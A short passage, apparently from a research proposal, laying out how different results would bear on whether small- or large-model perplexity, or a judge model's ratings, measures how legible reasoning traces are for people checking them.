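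If small-scorer surprisal predicted both reading time and correct answers beyond what length and word frequency predict, perplexity would count as a measure of legibility. If it predicted only reading time, it would be a measure of reading ease, and developers would need another way to measure whether people can check a trace. If a large scorer beat the small ones, that would suggest that inverse scaling does not carry over from prose to traces, perhaps because following an argument depends more on distant context than ordinary reading does. If the judge model's ratings predicted every outcome better, the main remaining argument for perplexity would be that it costs less to compute.
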